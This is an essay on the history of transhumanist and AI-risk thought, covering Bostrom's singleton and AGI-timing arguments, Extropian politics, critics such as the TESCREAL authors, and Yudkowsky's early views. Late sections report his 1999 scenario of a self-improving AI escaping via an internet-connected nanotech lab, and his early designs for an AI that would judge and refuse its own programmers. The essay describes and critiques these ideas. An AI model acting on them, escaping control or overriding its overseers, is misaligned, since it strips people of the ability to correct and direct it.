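In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its territory, including taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligence that nobody could thwart would all qualify. Even a moral code might qualify if enough people followed it and favoured others who did, because selfish people would then also have a reason to follow it.

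Any of these could stop the kind of arms race that Gubrud and Vinge feared, because an authority above both rivals could inspect them and punish either one for breaking its promise. Neither would then need to build a terrible weapon for fear that the other was building one.

Bostrom's other reason for wanting a singleton appears in an appendix to *Existential Risks*. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than people. Minds that spent some of their resources on unproductive hobbies would multiply more slowly than minds that only worked. If the hobbyists grew by 9 per cent a year and the others by 10, the hobbyists would shrink from half the population to about 1 per cent in 500 years. A country could tax the minds that only worked to make up the difference, but a country without such a tax would outgrow it. Bostrom thought preventing the hobbyists'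 decline might therefore require a singleton.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton, or single world power, would eventually form. He noted that humans had moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations, and argued that a project with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology might complete the process by stopping others from catching up. The historical trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because empires also break up. Partly because of such break-ups, the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now.

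### All the eggs in one basket

A singleton ends wars between independent states by putting an authority above them, but this also removes many of the ways people have escaped bad governments. Bostrom raised this objection himself. If one state ruins its economy, others may overtake it, some of its people can emigrate, and those who stay can learn from better-run countries. Under a bad singleton, people would have no other country to move to or learn from. Surveillance and mind control might also make rebellion impossible, so a tyranny could last forever. An authority created to prevent extinction could therefore cause another kind of existential disaster.

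Bostrom answered that a singleton need not resemble a dictatorship or a huge bureaucracy. Its inhabitants could make its decisions through elected representatives. It could contain many independent groups, as a liberal democracy does, and preserve different societies in case some failed. A superintelligent singleton might do little more than guarantee security, so that people hardly noticed it. He added that a state or an individual with a decisive technological lead might impose a singleton on everyone else, and that people might share the benefits more fairly if they created one beforehand.

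These answers show that a good singleton is possible, but not that people would get one or could keep it. A region inside it would be independent only as long as the top authority allowed. A singleton can by definition defeat every internal threat, and that power would also help officials who wanted to cancel an election. A constitution could forbid this, but somebody would have to enforce it against those officials. If a machine enforced it, people would again depend on its builders not having made a serious mistake.

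Whether a singleton is worth the risk depends on how dangerous the alternative is and how long the danger lasts. Suppose rival states have a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, while a singleton would end this danger but have a 30 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If the two disasters are equally bad, rival states are safer over a century, with a total risk of about 18 per cent. Over five centuries their risk rises to about 63 per cent, and the singleton is safer. People might do best to wait until they know how to prevent a singleton from becoming a tyranny, but they can wait only if nobody else creates one first.

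### How historians describe the turn to risk

"Boundless Expansion" was one of the Extropians' principles. In her 2021 chapter on the movement, "From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat", the historian of political thought Apolline Taillandier traces a shift from the Extropians' libertarian vision of open-ended growth to a concern with technologies that could threaten humanity as a whole. Bostrom's texts fit this account. By 2005 he regarded global security as the one non-negotiable requirement of transhumanism.

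Émile Torres, a critic of transhumanism and historian of the idea of human extinction, emphasises what stayed the same, arguing that Bostrom introduced existential risk as a danger to the posthuman future as well as to human survival. The 2002 paper supports this reading by counting failure to develop the technology needed for that future as a disaster in itself.

The change also took place largely inside the movement. Bostrom presented an early version of the paper at a Foresight gathering in April 2001 and thanked Hanson, Freitas, Gubrud and Joy for comments or discussions. In Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he invited suggestions and said that gloom was not the point. The paper then appeared in a journal founded by the World Transhumanist Association. These connections, and the threads expressing worry on the Extropians' list, suggest that Bostrom named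 fears the movement already had and gave them a higher priority.

### Shares in a superintelligence

Bostrom's recent proposal for who should own the most advanced AI is much less centralised than a world government. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggested that one or more companies should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that people and governments worldwide should be able to buy shares in them. AGI here means roughly AI that could transform the economy and national security. In his fullest example, a single leading company is based in the United States. Even rival powers may buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. The American government regulates the company but promises not to nationalise it, and some of the data centres are in other countries, which could seize them if the United States broke that promise.

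Bostrom relied on property law because it is old and well tested, unlike a newly invented institution. Powerful people in many countries would own shares in the company and so have a reason to defend the arrangement, and rival governments might be less eager to race against a company they partly owned. He also compared the options' inequality on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. He estimated world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. A national project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96, because 95.8 per cent of the world's people would have nothing. A United Nations project might include more people, but he doubted that those now in power would accept it or that it could move fast enough.

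This comparison is about financial stakes, and control could be much more concentrated. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others, which might go to founders, carry 1,000. If founders held 1 per cent of the shares, all of the 1,000-vote kind, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would cast about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely distributed too, but companies often give their founders extra votes so that they keep control.

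Property law also seems unlikely to hold under such pressure, since it works partly because courts and police are stronger than any company. A government might break a promise to gain a superintelligence, and a company that already had one might stop obeying the courts. Bostrom expects any arrangement to come under great strain, and mentions hardware that several parties could jointly disable as one possible safeguard. In a preface for LessWrong, he described his model as "basically the status quo" and said he was not very confident in it.

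A rival proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, comes closer to a singleton that countries agree on in advance. It favours an international project with a monopoly on developing AGI, and rules that make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Its preferred model is Intelsat, the organisation through which countries jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several should develop AGI.

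### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch a superintelligence, counting only the interests of people now alive. Since about 170,000 people die every day, he compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics had.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. An immediate launch increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of universal death below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit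 would be 33 per cent.

People could also wait while researchers make the machine safer. If people have an average of 40 years left and the death rate is constant, one in forty dies each year. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 20 per cent, it has to fall by about 2 percentage points in a year to make up for those deaths. But 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people are young enough that they are unlikely to die soon. At that rate, a fall of about 0.6 points would be enough. Assuming a constant death rate therefore makes short delays look considerably more harmful than they are.

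Bostrom's later models separate the time before anyone has the technology from the time after. He expects safety research to go fastest just after, when researchers can study the real system, and then to slow down. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then delay full deployment for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier would also slow development before that point. Bostrom also acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable.

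The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper as saying that superintelligence may be worth pursuing even with a "non-zero chance" of killing everyone. This understates the paper's limit, which is a 97 per cent chance. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called such support for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, is one of the people whose lives Bostrom wants to extend, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

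Another reader noticed that the simple model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people. The model therefore implies that it would be acceptable to kill nearly everybody so that the remaining few could live for 1,400 years, which most people would consider monstrous. The best wait is generally longer in Bostrom's versions for people who value extra centuries less than their next few decades, but these versions do not settle whether anybody may take this gamble on behalf of those who refuse it.

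He also left out future generations, who had been central to his case for reducing existential risk. In 2003 he had argued that, if they count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. But the 2002 paper had already considered people now alive, suggesting that a safe transition eighty years away might count as a disaster for them. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had left the longer view for future work and that other important factors would affect the best date overall. A defence in the comments on that paper compares the interests of existing people to one caucus in a "moral parliament", where several moral views have a say.

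The pause before deployment also requires a developer who can wait without being overtaken by a rival. Bostrom notes in his ownership paper that if one of several competing companies gives up a harmful product, another may sell it instead. A company with a long lead could hold back for a year, and so could a singleton, but everyone else would have to trust whoever ran it.

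## Markets, openness or democracy as protection against abuse

Under most of Bostrom's plans, people end up trusting someone far more powerful than they are. The Extropians hoped to avoid this by dividing power among many private owners, because they considered the state the most likely abuser. David Brin wanted everyone to be able to see what the powerful were doing. James Hughes wanted elected governments to regulate the new technologies and make sure everyone could use them.

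### Order without a ruler

The Extropians took their principle of Spontaneous Order largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that people trading freely can produce an order nobody designed. If tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without being told to or knowing why the price rose.

In 1991, T. O. Morrow wrote in *Extropy* about the economist David Friedman's proposal for law without a state, as Hughes (2002) recounts in *The Politics of Transhumanism*. People would pay competing firms to protect them. If a customer of one firm accused a customer of another of theft, the firms would usually hire a private judge, because fighting is expensive. A customer whose firm bullied him could switch to another, which nobody can do with a police force.

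The proposal depends on the firms being roughly equal in strength. The philosopher Robert Nozick, a libertarian himself, argued in 1974 that one firm would come to dominate each region and in effect become its government. A firm with the first superintelligence might dominate every region at once, and no rival could then protect its unhappy customers.

Advocates of property rights expected them to prevent carelessness as well as tyranny. Max More often argued that the air is dirty because nobody owns it, and that an owner would sue the polluters. By the same reasoning, a company that had to pay for all the damage its technology did would be careful. But a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 billion considers a project with a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion worth of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10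 million, so it will go ahead if it expects to earn $20 million. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but it would require an authority to enforce it.

The Extropians had more success with encryption. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while giving government agencies copies of the keys. Prosecutors also began investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose free program PGP let anybody encrypt email. Hal Finney helped write PGP and explained electronic cash to readers of *Extropy*.

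Each PGP user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt it. The program scrambled the message itself with a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer testing a billion billion values per second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the sender, so defence has an enormous advantage in encryption. Nobody has shown that it has a similar advantage against nanotechnology or disease.

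However, encryption protects only information. A tyrant who can't read a dissident's letters can still arrest her and demand the key. Encryption is also just as effective at hiding a murderer's plans.

More later softened his politics. In 2000 he replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society" and "Self-Direction", endorsed the rule of law, and wrote that his philosophy could suit several kinds of liberal society. He called freedom without responsibility "an adolescent's demand for license". But Hughes noticed that the economics books More recommended still strongly favoured doing without the state.

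### The people left behind

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, admired the Extropians' imagination but disliked their politics. He had been close to the Extropian Sasha Chislenko, who had escaped from the Soviet Union and regarded government as almost entirely evil. Chislenko once told him, only half joking, that somebody should meter the air and let those who could not pay suffocate. Goertzel adds that Chislenko was always generous in person and gave his ideas away for free.

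Goertzel was more disturbed by what Hans Moravec had told the critic Mark Dery in 1993. Dery asked what robots would do to society, and Moravec answered that it hardly mattered, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". When Dery objected to comparing the poorest people with extinct reptiles, Moravec said he would make the comparison. Goertzel conceded that Moravec was playing devil's advocate.

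Goertzel disagreed with the argument that wealth trickles down to the poor but thought it plausible, and he did not claim that free markets must hurt them. He complained that Extropians rarely made the argument, so he doubted that they took it seriously. When he suggested on their mailing list that compassion might be a universal value, subscribers replied with some insults and a few refutations in the style of the novelist Ayn Rand, then returned to their previous subject.

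Extropians replied that prices fall and technology spreads, as Sandberg and Kurzweil both argued. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, to which More and other Extropians contributed, gives the same answer and points out that fairly poor people now own things that only the rich could once buy. But it also concedes that intelligence amplification might at first go only to the richest, who would become cleverer and so richer still. The FAQ favours taxes and free services over a ban if a society finds this unacceptable.

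HIV drugs show how much the reply leaves out. In 2000 a year's treatment cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. The following year the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for about $350, and the price later fell to around $100. Competition caused much of the drop, but most patients were too poor to pay even the lower price. Governments and donors bought the drugs for them, and millions of people died before the supplies arrived. The drug seller also lost nothing by keeping a customer alive, whereas somebody who sells intelligence may be creating a rival, and so has a reason to keep the best version.

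Goertzel imagined cyborg despots selling air at fifty dollars a cubic metre and quoting old Extropian essays to justify it. He was relieved that the Extropians seemed very unlikely to gain any power. That now looks less certain, because the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has billions of dollars to invest, holds rather similar ideas. His 2023 manifesto for faster technology lists "patron saints" including Hayek, Friedman and the economist Julian Simon, all of whom were on More's reading list in 2000. This overlap doesn't show that he got his ideas from the Extropians.

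### Brin's two cities

Brin shared the Extropians' suspicion of authority and thought it one of the stranger strengths of Western culture. But he also feared small groups. In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, he wrote that the means of mass destruction, from atomic bombs to germs, were spreading so quickly that people had better become saner and wiser just as fast. He believed a singularity was likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", though that is only a reason to hope for one.

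Brin wanted more knowledge to circulate, whereas Bill Joy later concluded that people should limit it. Brin argued that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on people being able to check on one another. A scientist publishes her methods so that rivals can find her mistakes, and a company publishes its accounts so that investors can see whether it is bankrupt. He mocked the idea that encrypting every message would bring ultimate freedom. He also warned that people who learn to distrust even their best institutions may pull their society apart.

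*The Transparent Society*, Brin's book of the same year, opens with two future cities that have cameras on every lamp post. In the first, the pictures go to the police. In the second, anyone can look through any camera, including those in police headquarters, so citizens can watch the people who might be watching them. Brin thought cameras were coming in any case, and that people could choose only who would see the pictures.

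Advocates of encryption objected that the watchers will not let themselves be watched. A government can put cameras in the streets and keep its own offices secret on grounds of national security. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier added in 2008 that when one person has more power than another, equal disclosure helps the more powerful one more. A policeman who learns your name can search databases and open a file on you, while you can do very little with his. Brin answered that the powerful will find ways to watch the rest of us whatever we do, so secrecy mainly protects them.

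Both sides have been right at times. In 2020 the Minneapolis police first announced that George Floyd had died after a "medical incident". A teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on his neck, and a jury convicted the officer of murder. But Americans learned how many of their telephone records the National Security Agency was collecting only because Edward Snowden leaked the documents in 2013, and the government charged him with espionage.

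The video mattered because a court could send a policeman to prison. If a ruler's machines do the work of his soldiers and taxpayers, as Drexler feared, people might see everything he does but be unable to stop him. The public also needs a way to make sense of what it sees. A million cameras record 24 million hours of video a day. A government with a good AI could watch all of it, while citizens without one could watch almost none, so Brin's second city would gradually turn into his first.

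Brin's proposal works less well against a lone attacker, though he was among the first of these writers to worry about one. It kept cameras out of some indoor places, and a biologist with a grudge could work in one of them. Cameras in every home might catch the biologist, but few people would want to live in a city like that. The fear of discovery also does not deter someone who expects to die.

### Hughes's democratic transhumanism

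Hughes thought that the Extropians had made themselves politically helpless. If voters feared being poisoned, put out of work or left behind, promising them that the singularity would solve everything would not reassure them, and they would support a ban. *The Politics of Transhumanism* argued that only regulation by an accountable state could reassure them. For example, trade unions are less likely to fight automation if their members will get retraining and a safety net. People would also accept expensive treatments for ageing more readily if governments subsidised them. Hughes admitted that this would slow innovation at first, but expected it to help in the long run.

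Hughes found a model in Warren Wagar's *A Short History of the Future* (1989), an imaginary history in which a socialist world government introduces genetic enhancements slowly enough for most of humanity to move forward together. Falling prices alone might not let poorer people catch up if enhancements kept improving, but a government could hold back each new enhancement until most people had the previous one. If a single country refused to wait, its citizens would get ahead, which is presumably why Wagar's government had to rule the world. Hughes's plan then has the same problem as Bostrom's singleton, because people would have nowhere to go if that government became abusive.

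In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes also argued that rights should belong to persons, meaning beings with self-awareness and wishes for their own future, whether or not they are human. An upload or a person with heavily altered genes could then be a citizen. This might help prevent a conflict like the one de Garis predicted between humans and their successors, because both would live under the same laws. But it would protect ordinary people only as long as the cleverer citizens agreed to remain equal before the law.

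Hughes's evidence about transhumanists' own politics comes from the poll of the Extropians' list in early 2002:

| Political view | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Libertarian or anarchist | 56% |
| Liberal to left, in the American sense | 18% |
| Conservative or moderate, in the American sense | 5% |
| Other | 15% |
| Apolitical | 7% |

The figures add up to 101 per cent, presumably because of rounding. Hughes describes most of the "other" group as wanting a minimal state, which would bring the opponents of large government to around two thirds. He does not say how many people answered, and subscribers chose whether to take part. The poll is fair evidence that libertarians dominated that list, but weak evidence about transhumanists elsewhere, who, according to Hughes, were further to the left, especially in Europe.

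Even the list's regulars included some on the left. Damien Broderick expected robots to cause mass unemployment and wanted a guaranteed income for everybody. He called it an inheritance, since earlier generations had done the work that made the robots possible. David Berube, who wrote about "nanosocialism", doubted that companies would ever develop a machine that freed households from buying their goods. He also thought nanotechnology was so dangerous that it needed strong state control.

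Greg Burch gave the libertarian reply at EXTRO-5, where fear of governments was common. He said Extropians were surrounded by religious, Green and socialist opponents. He said they did not want to force their plans on anyone, but that individual autonomy was "fundamentally incompatible" with the limits that both conservatives and progressives wanted to impose.

Events that summer supported him. Six weeks later, the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to ban human cloning, even for medical research, although the Senate never passed the bill. Hughes wrote that liberal and social democracies have given minorities the most rights and respect, which is true compared with other systems. But Sweden, a democracy, sterilised about 63,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s, many of them under pressure. A government with the power to guarantee everyone an enhancement could also decide who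 should not have children, and Hughes would need courts and individual rights to prevent that. His position on that point was close to Burch's.

### Critics of the whole movement

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, thought that transhumanists of every party were making the same mistake. He knew them well from his time as a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Hughes ran. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) traced their three main hopes, superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance, to God's traditional attributes of omniscience, omnipotence and perfect goodness, respectively.

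For each hope, Carrico named something ordinary that people can only achieve together: well-tested knowledge, healthcare that patients freely consent to, and shared wealth. He believed these hopes distracted people from the politics. Someone who expects a machine to end scarcity has less reason to argue about who pays for a hospital this year, and may side with whoever promises to build the machine soonest. He wanted people to use technology to deepen democracy, and to use democracy to ensure technology benefits everyone.

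In the comments on *The Superlative Summary* (Carrico, 2007), an anonymous reader answered Carrico point by point. The reader agreed that literal immortality was wildly unlikely and that libertarian dogma was a nuisance, but argued that whether superintelligence is possible has to be judged on the evidence, however religious the believers sound. People take homeopathic pills and antibiotics from much the same motives, the reader pointed out, but only the antibiotics cure infections.

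This answers the comparison with God well, but not Carrico's complaint about politics, which applies whether or not the forecasts are true. The religious transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2009) conceded more in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*. He agreed that such exaggeration does practical harm but denied that transhumanism depends on it. The transhumanist Michael Anissimov, by contrast, said he openly embraced all three goals. Carrico (2009), in *Achievement of Superlative Futurology*, replied that they were not the sort of thing anyone could achieve.

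In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a harsher accusation against transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they grouped under the acronym TESCREAL. The last three are younger movements concerned with clear thinking, effective charity and the far future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the institute Gebru founded, presents their argument that the values behind much of the race for artificial general intelligence come from twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the race concentrates power and harms people who are already badly off, while talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps companies escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, which engineers can test. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises their view that these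 philosophies are a second wave of eugenics.

They have some evidence for the connection. In the mid-1990s Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023. Hughes describes a neo-Nazi who in 2000 joined a ring of linked transhumanist websites and called for state-enforced breeding. After Hughes exposed him, most participants abhorred his Nazism but could not agree to expel him, so the owner closed the ring. In 2002 the World Transhumanist Association formally denounced racialism and declared the man's views unacceptable.

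The old eugenics relied on governments to decide who could have children, whereas most Extropians wanted governments to have no say in it. But even without government control, people may not choose freely. If half the applicants for a job have paid for better memories, the other half will feel obliged to do the same. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, criticises transhumanists for discussing enhancement as though it took place outside the economy that will produce and sell it.

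In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in physics, argues that dreams of superintelligence and space colonies let billionaires treat every problem as a technical one and make the pursuit of more money look like a duty to humanity. He also thinks the dreams are mostly bad science, since Mars, for example, is less habitable than Earth was just after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. He concludes that the underlying problem is a society that allows anybody to become a billionaire. That conclusion does not depend on his scepticism about superintelligence. If he were wrong, somebody would own the superintelligence, and the problem would be more urgent.

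### Was there one movement to criticise?

Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied to Gebru and Torres in an essay that accused them of thinking like conspiracy theorists. They argued that each philosophy in the bundle has a progressive wing that the critics ignore, and that the left needs its own vision of the future. They were still objecting to the acronym in July 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times*. Thomas, a critic of the movement, also describes a libertarian wing and a left-leaning one led by Hughes.

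The charge of conspiracy thinking is unfair. One reader of the essay pointed out that nearly all the labels fit Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and a critic can describe that overlap without alleging a conspiracy. The writer Ozy Brennan gives a more careful answer in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen thinks delay kills people, yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. A medieval peasant would likewise see Republicans and Democrats as very similar. Brennan finds the acronym useful for pointing out such shared assumptions, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as though they held them all.

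Goertzel's case supports Brennan. Gebru and Torres include Goertzel in their bundle, citing him as a leading modern Cosmist. He wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, but ten years before the manifesto he had said that people must oppose the Extropians' mixture of technology and uncompassionate politics "with great vigor".

Political variety is a good defence against the charge that everybody in the movement shares one ideology, but not against the charge that the work concentrates power, because that depends on who can afford to do it. DAIR mocks a price of seven trillion dollars, which it attributes to Sam Altman of OpenAI. If artificial general intelligence costs even a tenth of that, only a few companies and governments will be able to build it, whatever their employees' politics.

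## How Yudkowsky went from advocate to opponent

Brennan could use Yudkowsky as the obvious example of somebody who wants to stop AI research, but in the 1990s few people were keener to see it succeed. In *Sites*, a message to the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, announced a web page titled "Staring into the Singularity". He wrote that the page tried to convey how incomprehensible a smarter mind would be, and that it offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

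Yudkowsky still believes, as he did when he was an advocate, that people could build a superintelligence, that it might improve itself very quickly, and that nobody could control it by force. He changed his mind first about what goals such a machine would have, and later about whether anybody knew how to choose them.

### Allegiance to the singularity

The page included an argument about speed, which the blogger Papworth (2005) quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. According to this argument, the regular doubling of computer speeds would accelerate once AIs did the research. If they ran on the computers they improved, each doubling would take half as long as the last, so if the first took two years, the whole series would end within four. This assumes that thinking is the only slow part of the work, which More doubted.

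In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Yudkowsky warned readers that if he had to choose between humanity and the superintelligences, he would side with the superintelligences. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date and not a prediction. He also wrote that every intelligent species either goes through a singularity or dies out first, and that humanity would be no exception. (Four years later he complained that Kurzweil's curves left no role for choice.)

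Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence soon because he expected the years before it to be dangerous, with the threat of a nanotechnology war that would make nuclear annihilation look sane. He thought a sudden AI takeoff would shorten that period. He therefore began by seeing human misuse of technology as the main danger and an uncontrolled AI as the way out. In *Re: Singularity?*, a message of August 1999, he described, as reassurance, how this might happen. Somebody would release the code for a self-improving AI, a nanotechnology laboratory would have left its equipment connected to the internet behind what humans call "security", and everything would be over "before anyone has time to panic".

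In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's role is "to become or create our successors". Moravec had said much the same, but he expected the successors to inherit human culture, while Yudkowsky trusted them because they would be smarter than humans.

Vinge replied to Yudkowsky's comment with a warning that successful ideologies often pair a "Good Thing" with an "Inevitable Tide of Time". He admitted that he felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment and took that as a reason to be careful. He added that the pairing is sometimes true, so people should watch what happens and compare it with their scenarios. His warning explains why the two claims are hard to argue with together, though it doesn't refute either one. Listeners have no reason to resist something they accept as good, or to ask whether it is good if they accept it as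 inevitable.

### The argument and the step he gave up

Yudkowsky's case for building a superintelligence, put together from his texts of 1998, goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody will create a mind far more intelligent than any person, and people will be unable to control it.
2. Right and wrong are matters of fact, which a mind can discover.
3. A more intelligent mind is better at discovering what is right, and it acts on what it discovers.
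4. Goals that programmers impose without good reasons break down or change their meaning as the mind rewrites itself.
5. People should therefore build such a mind as soon as possible and let it work out its own goals.

He later gave up the third step, which says that greater intelligence brings better goals.

At the time, Yudkowsky thought the real danger came from programmers who tried to keep control of the machine. Ordering it to serve humans would not help, he wrote, if it could come to count robots as humans or killing as service. He preferred a machine that held each goal only because of the reasons for it. If its reasoning went wrong, he expected it to lose its reasons for acting and stop, whereas a machine with imposed goals would carry on. He never showed that a machine with faulty reasoning would stop, and it might just as easily find bad reasons for a new goal.

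In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky put an 85 per cent chance on the claim that, at some level of intelligence, goals based on reasons are certain to replace arbitrary ones. He thought it nearly certain that this would happen in practice. His evidence was that unusually intelligent people already tend to replace the goals evolution gave them with their own. This suggests that intelligence makes people more likely to abandon old goals, but it is weak evidence about whether the new ones are good. A clever person may give up raising a family to look after the sick, or to play chess all day.

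The same essay lists sixteen reasons why humans and superintelligences might share a world. One is that superintelligences might have essentially arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that humans had programmed. Yudkowsky rated this "very slightly plausible". Bostrom, also commenting on Vinge's essay, saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence that cared only about park benches. Yudkowsky eventually came to agree with him.

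Even in 1998, Yudkowsky was unsure whether people would survive. He thought their fate depended on whether superintelligences needed our atoms, whether they valued us, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed the atoms and did not value us, he wrote, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and the arguments changed every month. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), a message to the Extropians, he admitted that he had got large parts of "Staring into the Singularity" wrong. He had assumed that ethical superintelligences would upgrade him to be one of them. He was still sure they would be ethical, but now thought that acting ethically might include taking people apart for spare atoms.

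He added that his dedication to the singularity hardly changed as the probability of such outcomes varied between 0 and 90 per cent. He was proud of this because it let him consider bad outcomes calmly, but it also meant that almost no evidence about the danger could change what he did.

Yudkowsky's dedication to building superintelligence rested on something like a bet. He reasoned that if some things really are good, a superintelligence will discover them and pursue them. If nothing is good, a world in which everybody dies is no worse than any other, so nobody loses by trying. He concluded that people should build it in either case.

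The bet leaves out a third possibility, that things matter to people because of the kind of creatures people are. A child's life can matter enormously to her parents even if no fact about the universe would persuade every possible mind to care about her. A superintelligence could then understand all human morality and still have no reason to act on it. The disputed step treats two claims as one, that a clever mind would know what is right and that it would care. Knowing and caring usually go together in people, who are born with some sympathy, but a skilled swindler knows exactly how his victims will feel and cheats them anyway.

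Yudkowsky had recognized in 1998 that morality might depend on the observer. He wrote that if it did, he "could be suicidally wrong", and decided to go ahead anyway. Ten years later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he wrote that his more embarrassing error had been to take "a mysterious view of morality". He also told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he saw in late 2002 what his early plans would have done.

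Some people still defend the step he gave up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that anyone who believes intelligence and goals are independent cannot regard education as a way of making people better. But education works on pupils who already want approval, fear shame and feel some pity. It may improve them a great deal without improving a machine that lacks those feelings.

### Friendly AI

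When Yudkowsky gave up the idea that intelligence brings good goals, he concluded that someone had to supply them, and he took on that work rather than opposing AI. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he had proposed an institution for reaching the singularity. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he dropped that document's plan to develop the AI as open-source software. In June 2001, he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a work of more than 200 pages on how to design an AI that wanted to help people.

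Yudkowsky thought most of the fears he had heard came from confusing machines with humans. People resent their masters, favour themselves and seize power because those habits helped their ancestors to have children. He thought such complicated habits would not appear in a program by themselves. This is a good answer to stories about robots that rebel out of pride, but by the same reasoning kindness will not appear by itself either. If a programmer leaves it out, the machine may harm people while pursuing whatever it was built to do, even though it has none of these human vices.

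Yudkowsky rejected restraining a machine with unbreakable rules, because it could rewrite its own program. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. He wanted kindness to be the machine's own goal. It would then reject any change to its goals that would lead it to hurt anybody, just as Gandhi cared about people too much to choose to become evil.

Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to be able to correct its makers. It would treat what they told it about right and wrong as evidence rather than as final. If a programmer typed something cruel by mistake, the machine should work out that he had not meant it. Yudkowsky proposed testing this with what he called wisdom tournaments, in which the programmers would give a copy of the machine false information, shut down half its mind and deliberately introduce faults, then see whether it still made decent choices.

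He used the same idea to guard against selfish programmers. Once the machine had matured, it would refuse any request from a programmer that it would refuse from anybody else, such as a demand for a private fortune or an army. Yudkowsky argued that people can misuse any tool because a tool does not know what it is for. A toaster oven, for example, will make toast or burn down a kitchen. A machine that understood its purpose well enough to resist misuse would no longer be a tool. He compared the machine he wanted to build to Martin Luther King.

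This protects people from programmers who become greedy after they have built the machine properly, and perhaps from prejudices the programmers do not know they have. It does much less against a programmer who is malicious from the start, since he can leave out the parts that would let the machine judge him. He could tell it that his own wishes are the standard of right and wrong, and a machine that corrects its own errors would then learn to serve him better. That same month, Voss had hoped for an independent and benign machine. Yudkowsky's plan for the machine did not include a way to make sure that only decent people built it, and nobody else had one.

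Yudkowsky was still very confident. He expected the work on Friendliness to take at most a tenth of the programming hours that the rest of the AI would need, so a careful project would lose little time to a careless one. He opposed regulation because he thought that legislators would demand unbreakable rules, which would not work, and that a court could not check whether programmers had been honest with themselves. He also opposed Joy's call for relinquishment. When Joy wrote that "we" must give up these technologies, Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed, and that anyone who claimed to be able to turn the whole planet away from computing should first get rid of nuclear weapons as a test.

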